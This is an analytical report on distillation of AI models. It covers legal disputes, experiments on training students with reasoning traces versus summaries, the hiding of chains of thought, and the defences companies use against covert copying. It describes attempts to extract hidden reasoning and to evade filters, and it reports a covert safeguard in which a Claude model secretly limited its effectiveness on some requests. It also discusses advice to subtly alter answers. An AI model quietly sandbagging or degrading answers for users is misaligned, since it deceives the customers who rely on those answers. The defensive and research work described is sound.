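Many people found Anthropic's complaint in February funny. Lichtenberg quotes a Reddit user's reply, "How the turn tables", and notes that five months earlier Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US companies say fair use entitles them to train on other people's writing, but they object when others train on their models' outputs.

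US AI companies also train on one another's outputs. Elon Musk confirmed in testimony that xAI had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to *Elon Musk Testifies xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Model Outputs*, an anonymous digest and so a weak source. If that's right, OpenAI's terms didn't stop a rival subject to US courts. xAI now forbids its business customers to train any AI system on Grok's outputs without permission.

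Anthropic replies that the deception makes the difference. It calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objects to the fake accounts and to laboratories using distillation to take abilities from competitors. The lawsuit that book authors brought against Anthropic partly supports this distinction. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later paid to settle the piracy claims. By the same reasoning, training on Claude's answers could be acceptable while lying to obtain them is not. But on this principle, Anthropic was also wrong to pirate the books.

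The reply is weaker against websites that have their own terms. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement and had continued after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputes the claims. Anthropic makes much the same complaint about the Chinese laboratories, except that it also accuses them of using fake accounts. If Reddit's contract argument succeeds, Anthropic will have a stronger case against distillers but may have to pay Reddit.

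OpenAI's consumer terms are one-sided too. OpenAI may use people's conversations to improve its services unless they opt out, but they may not use its answers to build a competing model. The arrangement for businesses is more balanced, because OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI say they won't train on business customers' content by default.

None of this excuses using thousands of false identities or stolen credit cards. But it makes the wider claim that a developer should control whatever others learn from its model's text hard to accept, especially since the companies tell their customers that they own that text.

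### What the terms do to research

Academic groups have trained models on commercial models' answers since the first chatbots. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on examples written by an OpenAI model. They allowed only non-commercial use, citing OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models as one reason. The terms didn't prevent the research, but they helped keep companies from using the result.

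Two cheap reasoning models from early 2025 show how unclear the rules are. A team from Stanford and the University of Washington trained one on about 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini. Google could argue that this model competes with Gemini, although a model that cheap poses little commercial threat. A Berkeley team trained the other on reasoning from QwQ, an open-weight model from Alibaba. That team seems safer from such a claim, but it also used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to tidy up the text.

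Researchers who study distillation have a similar problem. To measure what a student model learns from commercial models, *The Distillation Game* had to train one on their answers. *DistillGuard* used a Qwen teacher, which is easier to do lawfully but provides less evidence of what Chinese laboratories gain from Claude.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly lets others distil it. A careful American university that wants a strong teacher model without legal risk may therefore choose a Chinese one, while a Chinese laboratory that ignores the terms uses Claude. American models lose influence over open research, and this does nothing to hold back the laboratories the terms are meant to stop. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers have dropped or redesigned because of the terms, so the loss could be small.

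The accusations of 2026 made some researchers fear a crackdown on distillation. Fedasiuk cites Lambert's post *The distillation panic* for the point that every AI laboratory distils. He warns that if American companies made only models that nobody could distil, two or three frontier developers would benefit at everyone else's expense. He also describes software engineers who rely on Chinese open models and worry about the cost of restrictions. Their worry is reasonable, but it is more about a government ban than about terms of service, which the companies rarely seem to enforce against universities.

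The most direct effect on academics so far is probably extra checks, which require some time and paperwork from real students. Anthropic says fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it tightened verification there.

A research exemption could reduce the legal uncertainty. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" that would protect researchers from legal action and account bans when they test AI systems for safety in good faith. It would have to be extended to cover training. OpenAI's exception for private classifiers is another possible template, but it would need to allow distribution, because researchers publish their work.

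Publication also makes an exemption risky, because a dataset of Claude's answers on a public website is as useful to Moonshot as to Stanford. Universities sometimes work with companies, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University did with Meituan, so a company could benefit from a university's exemption. Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's terms already allow each company to approve projects one by one, but then the developer decides who may study its model and could refuse a critic.

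A limit on volume might work better. A limit of 100,000 answers per project would allow both Alpaca's 52,000 examples and the 1,000 from Gemini. DeepSeek's first reported campaign, which Lambert thought negligible, was only 1.5 times that limit, while Alibaba's was more than a thousand times. Laboratories could still split a large collection among many fake research groups, so the developer would need to tell when supposedly separate projects belonged to the same customer.

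## What is gained and lost by hiding a model's reasoning?

A company that can't enforce a ban on training with its model's outputs can still withhold the text most useful for that training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning traces and show customers a summary at most. Experiments suggest that student models usually learn less without the full traces, sometimes much less, though how much less depends on the student, the task and how much the summary reveals. Most of the harm from hiding the traces falls on paying customers and outside researchers.

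### Why a student learns more from the steps

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) includes a maths problem that shows the difference. The problem is to find the number k for which ka + b points in the same direction as a − 3b or the opposite one, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2).

The answer is k = −1/3. The steps are:

a − 3b = (1 + 9, 2 − 6) = (10, −4)

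ka + b = (k − 3, 2k + 2)

Such vectors are multiples of each other, so (k − 3) ÷ 10 = (2k + 2) ÷ (−4)

−4k + 12 = 20k + 20, so k = −1/3

A student trained on the answer alone has only a few tokens to learn from. Training makes the student more likely to produce "−1/3" after this question, but it can do that by memorising the pair, which won't help with the next question. A student trained on the steps learns to turn "same or opposite direction" into "one is a multiple of the other" and then into an equation, which works for any two vectors. It also learns to write out its working before it answers. That helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that answers at once can do very little calculation first.

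Real traces are longer and messier. The security firm Xint says the abandoned approaches and corrections in them make them much richer training data than final answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. A student model trained on a trace in which its teacher corrects a sign error may learn to check its own signs. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers.

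### Traces, summaries and answers compared

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech put 10,000 questions to DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on different parts of R1's replies. For one version, they had another model condense R1's reasoning into the sort of summary commercial APIs provide. MATH500 is a set of competition maths problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and maths.

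| Training data from R1 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Only the full traces gave large gains. Answers and summaries helped Llama a little and made Qwen worse, probably because the new training disrupted the tuning Qwen's developers had already done for tests like MATH500. Even full traces didn't always help. On a coding test, they raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% but cut Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%.

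The same paper tests the effect of hiding reasoning fairly directly. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, is about as good as R1 on JEEBench (85.1% against 87.1%), but it shows only its answers and summaries of its reasoning. Qwen scored 43.7% after training on R1's traces and 27.6% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, slightly less than before any training. Adding the summaries to the answers cut Qwen's score to 1.6%. Qwen had probably stopped answering in a usable form by then, so that score is a poor measure of what the summaries contained. Still, a follower choosing between two equally good teachers should clearly prefer the one that shows its reasoning.

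American companies gain less by hiding traces because followers can already learn from R1 and its successors. Hiding a trace protects only the capabilities that no open model has.

Summaries did much better in a larger experiment. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers and had other models shorten them to 9–21% of their original length. They trained four students, with 0.8 billion to 20 billion parameters, and tested them mostly on maths, science, medicine and common sense. Full traces always gave the best results, but often by a small margin. A Qwen student with 9 billion parameters scored 86.6% after training on full traces and 83.4% or 81.7% after training on shortened ones, depending on which model shortened them. Training on answers alone gave at most 78.1%, and under one training method the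 score was only 55% because nearly all the student's replies hit the length limit.

Shortened traces also made training two to almost eight times faster, so a follower short of chips might choose them anyway. Cutting the full traces off at the same length usually worked no better than rewriting them, and often worked worse, especially for the smallest student.

The two papers probably disagree about summaries because their summaries kept different amounts of the method. Griot and colleagues told the shortening models to preserve the essential logical steps. Zhang and colleagues imitated commercial summaries, and the example they give from GPT-5.4 mini consists mostly of statements that the model will compute the vectors and set up a proportion, without doing either. Griot and colleagues also used far more examples, which may explain part of the difference. If the main reason is what the summaries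 kept, developers face a tradeoff, because a summary detailed enough for a customer to check the work is also good training data.

### OpenAI's study of hacking skills

OpenAI made a similar comparison for cyber capability, which it described on 20 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a student model trained on many of its models' harmless outputs about coding and defensive security may acquire skills that also work for attacks. The student wouldn't inherit the safeguards that make the teacher refuse to help attackers.

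OpenAI started each run from the same pretrained student. The baseline run used the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions (the commands a model runs and their results) that a customer normally sees. The other run gave the student the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The training tasks were coding and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI first fine-tuned the students on the teacher's work and then applied some reinforcement learning.

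After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning the result was mixed. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with exact traces stayed ahead only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other student won when they had less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also says the advantage lasted at higher "inference budgets", the computing power a model may use while working on a task. The programmer Andrew O'Shei's blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) describes a simple win for exact traces and omits the mixed result, which is inconvenient for OpenAI.

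A likely explanation is that student models copy the length of their teacher's reasoning as well as its method, and then reach the length limit before they finish. In the experiment by Griot and colleagues, students trained on full traces hit the limit on up to 15% of questions, while the mid-sized students trained on shortened traces did so on 1% or fewer.

OpenAI concludes that protecting its reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber-attack skills. The study gives some support for that. The traces helped when more computing power was used, which is the worrying case because a serious attacker would pay for it. But the student model trained on visible content did better in part of the comparison, so hiding traces looks like a partial defence. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide them.

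### What a developer can show

Showing the full reasoning trace is the most useful option for both customers and copiers. Most closed models show a summary instead. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries have a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter the length of the reasoning they describe.

A model halfway through a long task needs its earlier reasoning, but storing that reasoning for every customer is a burden. OpenAI's server therefore encrypts the reasoning trace and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with each request, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains. The model can then continue where it left off without the customer seeing its reasoning. Alternatively, the company can keep the trace on its own servers and give the customer a reference to it. Companies often combine either method with a summary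 of the reasoning. A company can also show only the final answer.

Researchers have proposed showing reasoning traces that are bad for training other models. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, the teacher model chooses its words so that its reasoning still works but a student model trained on it learns less. In one test, with the teacher's accuracy at 80%, this cut the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the traces look reasonable, but some contain oddities such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The researcher who presented the work was sure that copiers could get around it. Customers would also be reading reasoning that the company had deliberately made worse, which removes much of the point of showing it.

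### How the companies' policies changed

OpenAI began the practice of hiding a model's reasoning in September 2024 with o1-preview, its first reasoning model. ChatGPT users saw only a summary of the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for this. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI gave users more detailed summaries for o3-mini, but it still withheld the original text.

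Google and Anthropic were more open at first. Google showed the reasoning of its experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Both companies switched to summaries in May 2025. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues described a short summary and a final answer as the usual output of a commercial API.

The companies have since restricted the encrypted traces too. In August 2026, researchers showed they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and all three companies changed their systems. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, tie each trace to the conversation that produced it. If the customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed, and OpenAI's older models can't read the new models' traces, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

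Anthropic also stops older Claude models from reading newer ones' reasoning traces. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that a Claude Sonnet 5.5 trace works only for the organisation that made the original request. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says these limits, along with filters and faster bans, cut the reasoning that distillers extract by 90–99%.

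The leading Chinese developers mostly don't hide their models' reasoning, because they release open-weight models, which can't hide it from whoever runs them. Anyone with enough hardware can read every token that Kimi K3 generates. The same is true of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight series, whose largest model Griot and colleagues used as a teacher.

### What customers lose

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to trace faults in long automated jobs. He grants that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices.

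Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice twice. The log shows both payments but no reason for the second. The reasoning trace might show that the agent misread the invoice number, which calls for clearer instructions, or that it tried again because the bank's confirmation never arrived, which calls for a fix to the payment software. A summary such as "I'll process the outstanding invoice" fits both explanations, so a developer who sees only the summary has to guess the cause, change something and wait to see whether the error happens again.

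The payments can be substantial. Zhang and colleagues put the price of 10,000 replies from GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28, with output at $4.50 per million tokens. Taking the median summary and the median ratio of trace to summary:

592 × 4.2 = about 2,490 hidden tokens per reply

10,000 × 2,490 ÷ 1 million × $4.50 = about $112

So nearly two-thirds of the bill was for reasoning that the customer couldn't read. This estimate is rough, since medians aren't averages. Customers do benefit from hidden reasoning because it improves the answers, but they can't check the count and have to trust the company that bills them.

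The newest restrictions make it harder for customers to switch models. Customers can't carry encrypted reasoning to another company's model, and they now also lose it if they switch to an older, cheaper model from the same company to finish a long job. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to fit Anthropic's limits.

Some reasons to hide traces have nothing to do with distillation. Traces can contain an app's confidential instructions, a company's safety policies or private information about a user, and the app's users probably shouldn't see all of that. These concerns support letting the business that built the app decide what its users see, but they don't explain why the business itself can't read the traces.

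### What researchers lose

A model's reasoning trace may not accurately show how it reached its answer, and researchers need to read the trace to find out. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Outsiders can repeat the test on R1 because its traces are public. With a closed model that shows only a summary of its reasoning, they can see whether the hint changed the answer, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the full trace did.

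AI companies themselves rely on this text. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* that keeping the chain of thought monitorable is a core research goal. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for how well it is meeting that goal.

OpenAI gave its best reply when it launched o1. It argued that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company shouldn't train it to be polite or to follow content rules. A company that follows this policy won't want customers to read the traces. If it had to publish every trace, it would have a strong incentive to clean them up, which could hide what a monitor is looking for. This is a good argument for hiding raw traces from the public, but a much weaker one against showing them to researchers, who wouldn't mind unpolished text.

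Companies still give some outsiders access to raw reasoning. When Anthropic switched to summaries in 2025, it told customers who needed the raw text for advanced work to contact its sales team. OpenAI showed reasoning traces from GPT-5 to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Vetted access like this only slightly weakens the company's protection against copying, since a researcher checking for honesty needs hundreds or thousands of traces, while Chinese laboratories collect millions of exchanges.

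Giving selected researchers access to hidden reasoning has a weakness: the company chooses them and can turn down critics. If the researchers can't publish the traces, nobody else can check their conclusions. A company could reduce this second problem by letting other groups run their own tests on the same traces inside a secure system and publish only the results. Researchers without access can study open models, and most of the best ones are Chinese, but a finding about Kimi K3 may not hold for Claude.

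### What a copier can still use

Hiding traces now can't undo earlier leaks. The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in 2026 also gave several open-weight models 90 questions, along with the first few words of a closed model's trace to continue. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation", and Moonshot denies that it distilled Kimi K3. Similar text could also have reached Moonshot through transcripts that other people posted online.

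Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, its final answers often contain much of the method. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the vector problem, its final answer included the whole derivation and was far more useful than the summary. Customers want the method, because an unexplained "−1/3" isn't much use to a student or an engineer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding reasoning doesn't by itself stop others from acquiring it.

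Coding agents reveal even more because they have to act on the customer's files. A customer who asks Claude to fix a bug can record which files it opened, which test it ran, what it changed when the test failed and whether the second attempt passed. This record is close to a trace of the work, and no company can hide it without making the agent useless. Such records may partly explain why the student model trained on visible content did so well in OpenAI's study, since its data included tool interactions.

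Some kinds of copying don't need the model's reasoning. Anthropic says that campaigns against Claude collected finished responses, or had it generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum also lists, separately from the copying of reasoning, a method in which copiers feed the same prompts to the student and the teacher for reinforcement learning. Even the bare answer to the vector problem is valuable in reinforcement learning, because a program can use it to check which of the student's own attempts end in −1/3.

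## How are covert copying campaigns detected and blocked?

Anthropic and OpenAI use several defences together because copiers can usually get past any single check. The companies vet new accounts, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, filter requests, restrict where hidden reasoning can go and ban offenders. Anthropic also bills for some blocked requests. By the companies' own measurements, these defences have sharply cut how much hidden reasoning copiers can extract. The defences do much less to protect ordinary answers, which copiers can collect by asking ordinary questions.

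### Opening an account

A copier needs many accounts, so the first defence is to make accounts harder to open. Anthropic does this with ID checks and stricter vetting for its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after a campaign against its models in July 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

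How long an account survives matters more than what it costs. Suppose an account costs $20 and sends 850 requests a day, the average at the peak of Alibaba's campaign against Claude. If it lasts 30 days, it sends 25,500 requests, and the copier spends about $800 on accounts for every million requests. If the company bans it after two hours, it sends about 70 requests, so a million requests take about 14,000 accounts:

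14,000 × $20 = $280,000

An ID check that doubled the price of an account would add $800 to the first bill and $280,000 to the second. Sign-up checks are therefore much more useful to a company that also bans quickly. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts. A copier can respond by sending only a few requests from each account, but then it needs more accounts or more time.

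### Linking accounts to each other

On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI received 16,000 requests that followed a pattern used to extract hidden reasoning. They came from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each, so a limit on each account would not have caught them. OpenAI found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and The Tribune reports that the company had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. The activity had begun at low volume on 1 July. OpenAI attributes a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and isn't sure that a single actor ran the rest.

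Accounts run by one operator tend to share traits that let investigators link them. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. The NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests, and volumes more typical of a large business than of one person.

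Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Ten employees of a start-up may pay with one card, and a keen programmer may hit the limit on the first day. Together, the signs are much stronger evidence of copying. If each of three signs appears in one in 100 ordinary accounts, and the signs are independent, then one in a million ordinary accounts shows all three. The true share would be higher because real signs aren't independent, and a busy new start-up might show several.

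A copier has to use different payment cards, internet connections, prompts and schedules for its accounts to keep them from being linked to each other, which takes money and work. Many copiers leave this to relays, which resell access to the models. Anthropic found one relay network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Banning such a network also cuts off the students and programmers who bought access from it.

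### Filtering requests and replies

The next layer is a classifier, a model trained in this case to distinguish attempts to extract reasoning from all other text. Anthropic's classifier has two stages. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and outside teams try to get past it, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The classifier covers Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, and Anthropic plans to add it to any future model good enough to attract copiers.

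Two-stage filters typically run a cheap check on every request and a slower, more accurate check on the ones that look suspicious. Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those:

2% × 5% = 0.1%

Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. The example uses two invented rates to show how combining two mediocre checks can produce a fairly precise one.

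OpenAI uses one set of classifiers to screen inputs and another to screen outputs, including data that the model passes to other software tools, according to OKdiario. It also trains the model to refuse to reveal its hidden reasoning while still explaining its answers. Since the July campaign, it has added checks that run as the model writes and hold back text that might expose its reasoning, Tom's Hardware reports.

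These filters force a copier to make more attempts for each reasoning trace it gets. They are much weaker against a copier that only wants good code, because its individual requests look ordinary and the copying is visible only in the pattern across many requests.

### Keeping reasoning where it was made

Copiers have tried to get a model to reveal encrypted reasoning outside the conversation that produced it. Anthropic now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match.

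On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created an encrypted reasoning block and other accounts in the same organisation can use it. This makes bans more damaging to copiers, who could previously save encrypted reasoning from one account and continue decoding it from another after a ban. Now they lose whatever they haven't yet decoded.

Anthropic first applied the matching rule to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. Older accounts are still exempt on several models, including Opus 5.5, so they are presumably more valuable to copiers.

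Honest developers have to adapt too. A conversation with a coding agent can grow too long for the model to handle, so many applications replace the older messages with a summary. That changes the history, and the API rejects the next request. Anthropic thinks this is the most common reason customers have to change their software.

A developer can switch to Anthropic's own summarising tool, which was still in testing when Anthropic recommended it, or tell the API to discard the affected reasoning. Claude may then have to repeat some of that reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for, and recommends discarding reasoning only as a stopgap.

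The rules have some benefits for customers. When a conversation's history doesn't change, the API can reuse stored text more often, which makes requests cheaper and faster. Reasoning can contain private information, so limiting it to one account protects people whose transcripts leak. Anyone who uses Claude through Anthropic's own apps doesn't need to change anything.

### Bans and bills

OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week in 2026, and it says the pace rose markedly over the summer. The increase could mean more copying or better detection. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network.

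Anthropic bans accounts too, and also limits some users' volume. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block. Without a charge, a copier could try thousands of variations and pay only for those that worked. Suppose that one attempt in 500 succeeds and each contains 20,000 tokens of input, at $5 per million:

20,000 ÷ 1 million × $5 = $0.10 per attempt

500 × $0.10 = $50 per trace

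A million traces would then cost $50 million in input tokens, compared with $100,000 if the copier paid only for successes. This assumes that Anthropic charges the list price for every blocked attempt and that the copier pays. A copier using a stolen card wouldn't, though larger bills may lead the bank to cancel the card sooner.

Anthropic charges for a blocked request only if the filter that blocked it has what the company says is an error rate below 0.1%. A few innocent customers will still pay for requests that Claude never answered.

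### The reported results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says "early evidence" suggests that its new defenses cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from its platform by around 90–99%. No outsider has checked the figure. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would overstate the reduction if a copier found a method that escaped detection.

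A laboratory that collected 100 billion reasoning tokens would have 25 times the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

100 billion × 10% = 10 billion

100 billion × 1% = 1 billion

After a 90% cut, the laboratory would still have more than twice the data it needed for a model like R1, but after a 99% cut it would have only a quarter. A newer model would probably take more data, and a copier could collect for longer, so we can conclude only that a 90% cut may not be enough.

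On 20 November, OpenAI reported tests in which automated attackers tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning, adapting their attempts to the models' responses. The attackers could see only what a customer sees, according to IT之家. Averaged across six attacker models, they recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its first set of safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

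OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody independent has confirmed the numbers. One attacker may also have done much better than the average. If a 0.2% success rate applies to each attempt, a copier needs about 500 attempts to get one trace, up from about two. A patient copier could still get a few traces, but collecting millions would take hundreds of millions of attempts, which should be much easier to notice.

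The two companies' figures don't show which one is better protected, because Anthropic measured how much copiers were taking from a service with real customers, while OpenAI measured how often simulated attacks worked. Anthropic also concedes that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt against its new defences. OpenAI's test partly fills that gap because its attackers adapted, but a laboratory with experienced engineers and several months might find methods that an automated attacker misses.

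### Innocent customers

A false-positive rate under 0.1% sounds negligible, but legitimate customers send far more requests than copiers do. Assume a billion legitimate requests and 3 million copying requests a day, a filter that catches 99% of the copying, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

1 billion × 0.1% = 1 million legitimate requests blocked

3 million × 99% = 2.97 million copying requests blocked

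1 million ÷ 3.97 million = about 25%

So about a quarter of the blocked requests would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Three million a day was roughly Alibaba's peak, and the billion is only an assumption. The share rises as copying falls:

| Copying requests a day | Copying requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.97 million | 1 million | 25% |
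| 300,000 | 297,000 | 1 million | 77% |
| 30,000 | 29,700 | 1 million | 97% |

If the defences deter copiers, most of the remaining blocks will fall on honest customers, even though the filter is no less accurate. To keep honest customers' share of blocks at 25% after copying fell by 90%, a company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Anthropic gives only an upper limit for its rate, so the rate may already be that low.

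Long tasks increase the chance of a mistake. If an agent sends 100 requests to finish a job and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

The filter's errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as a teacher who keeps asking for full working or a researcher who studies how models reason. Most customers would never notice the filter, and a few would find Claude almost unusable for their work. A company can limit the damage by telling people why it blocked them and letting them appeal, but the explanations also help copiers learn what the filter catches.

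### Altered answers

More controversially, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected copiers, so that the copiers pay for data that makes their models worse, or at least no better. A copier may train on slightly bad answers for weeks, whereas if it were blocked, it would know that it had to try something else.

*Antidistillation Sampling* provides some evidence, from experiments on two sets of maths problems, that changing the reasoning written by the model being copied can hinder copying. The method would do less against copiers who see only a summary of that reasoning and the answer.

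Altered answers also force the copier to check everything it collects, even if only one answer in 20 might be bad. Checking is easy for code, which the copier can run, and for maths problems with known solutions, but hard for legal analysis or medical advice, where a subtle error looks much like a correct answer. The agencies say that Chinese companies already have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures.

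The same difficulty makes altered answers dangerous for honest customers, who are least able to detect a bad answer in the subjects where altering works best. If a company altered answers instead of blocking requests in the example above, a million legitimate requests a day would get worse answers, and nobody would tell the customers. A lawyer whose request Claude refuses can go elsewhere, but one who receives a subtly wrong contract summary may rely on it.

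A company could alter answers only for networks it was confident were copying, but this would help only partly because ordinary people whose requests pass through those networks would receive the altered answers too. According to Anthropic, these people include Kimi and DeepSeek customers who didn't know that Claude was answering them.

Anthropic has already tried a similar covert safeguard and apologised for it. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety documentation said that the model would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its own effectiveness on them without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" and quotes Anthropic telling Wired that it "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and the API would give a reason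 for refusing.

That safeguard targeted people building advanced AI, who may not be copying Claude, but Anthropic's reason for hiding it applies equally to distillation. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. This is a serious argument for the agencies' advice. But customers can't check that false positives are rare, and once they know that a company sometimes gives deliberately poor answers, they have reason to doubt the good ones. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

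In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". These could include altered answers, or only measures such as its limits on reasoning. For a general-purpose assistant, refusing openly seems better than secretly altering answers, because it doesn't expose honest customers to hidden errors, though it gives up some ability to deceive copiers.

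### Sharing signals

A copier can spread its work across several companies so that none of them sees enough to be suspicious. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese developers do this, and that their software automatically switches to another route when a company blocks one. If Anthropic blocked a campaign on its own service, the campaign could therefore continue through OpenAI or a cloud provider that hosts Claude.

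The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and routers compare their records. Suppose a copier sends 2,000 requests a day to each of three companies, using the same payment details and similar prompts. Each company might ignore the small cluster it sees, but together they see 6,000 requests a day, and once one of them confirms the copying, the other two know what to look for. The copier then needs separate identities and prompts for each company, which removes much of the advantage of spreading requests across companies.

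Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings from July with the Frontier Model Forum and with government channels, and worked with outside providers to stop accounts whose traffic passed through their services. OpenAI still has to make the protections on partner-hosted versions of its models as strong as those on its own products.

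Safeguards need to cover every route to a model because a copier needs only one weak one. Anthropic's limits on reasoning cover accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own. A cloud provider may have less incentive to be strict than the model's developer, since it earns money from the traffic and doesn't lose a technical lead to the copier.

Shared signals can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly links a university laboratory to a copying network and passes on its details, the laboratory could lose access to every leading American model in the same week, and it may not know which company to appeal to. Companies could investigate one another's warnings before banning anyone, which would be slower but fairer. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to raise awareness of copying without discouraging legitimate uses, including authorised distillation.

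### Copiers adapt

*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, calls the industry's defences "necessary, but insufficient". Copiers change their methods when a filter starts to work. Anthropic has blocked several reworded attempts to extract its models' reasoning, and OpenAI expects attempts to become more sophisticated as its models improve.

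Buying other people's conversations with a model may be the hardest response to stop. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to block but calls these purchases "an elusive vector". Real customers wrote the prompts for their own purposes, so filters have nothing suspicious to detect. The AI company also can't see the sale, which takes place between a relay or data vendor and a laboratory.

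Anthropic's account limits protect any encrypted reasoning in those transcripts, because the buyer's accounts can't use it, but they don't protect the visible answers or the record of what a coding agent did. Anthropic can reduce the supply by closing relays faster, but it can't recall conversations that someone has already saved.

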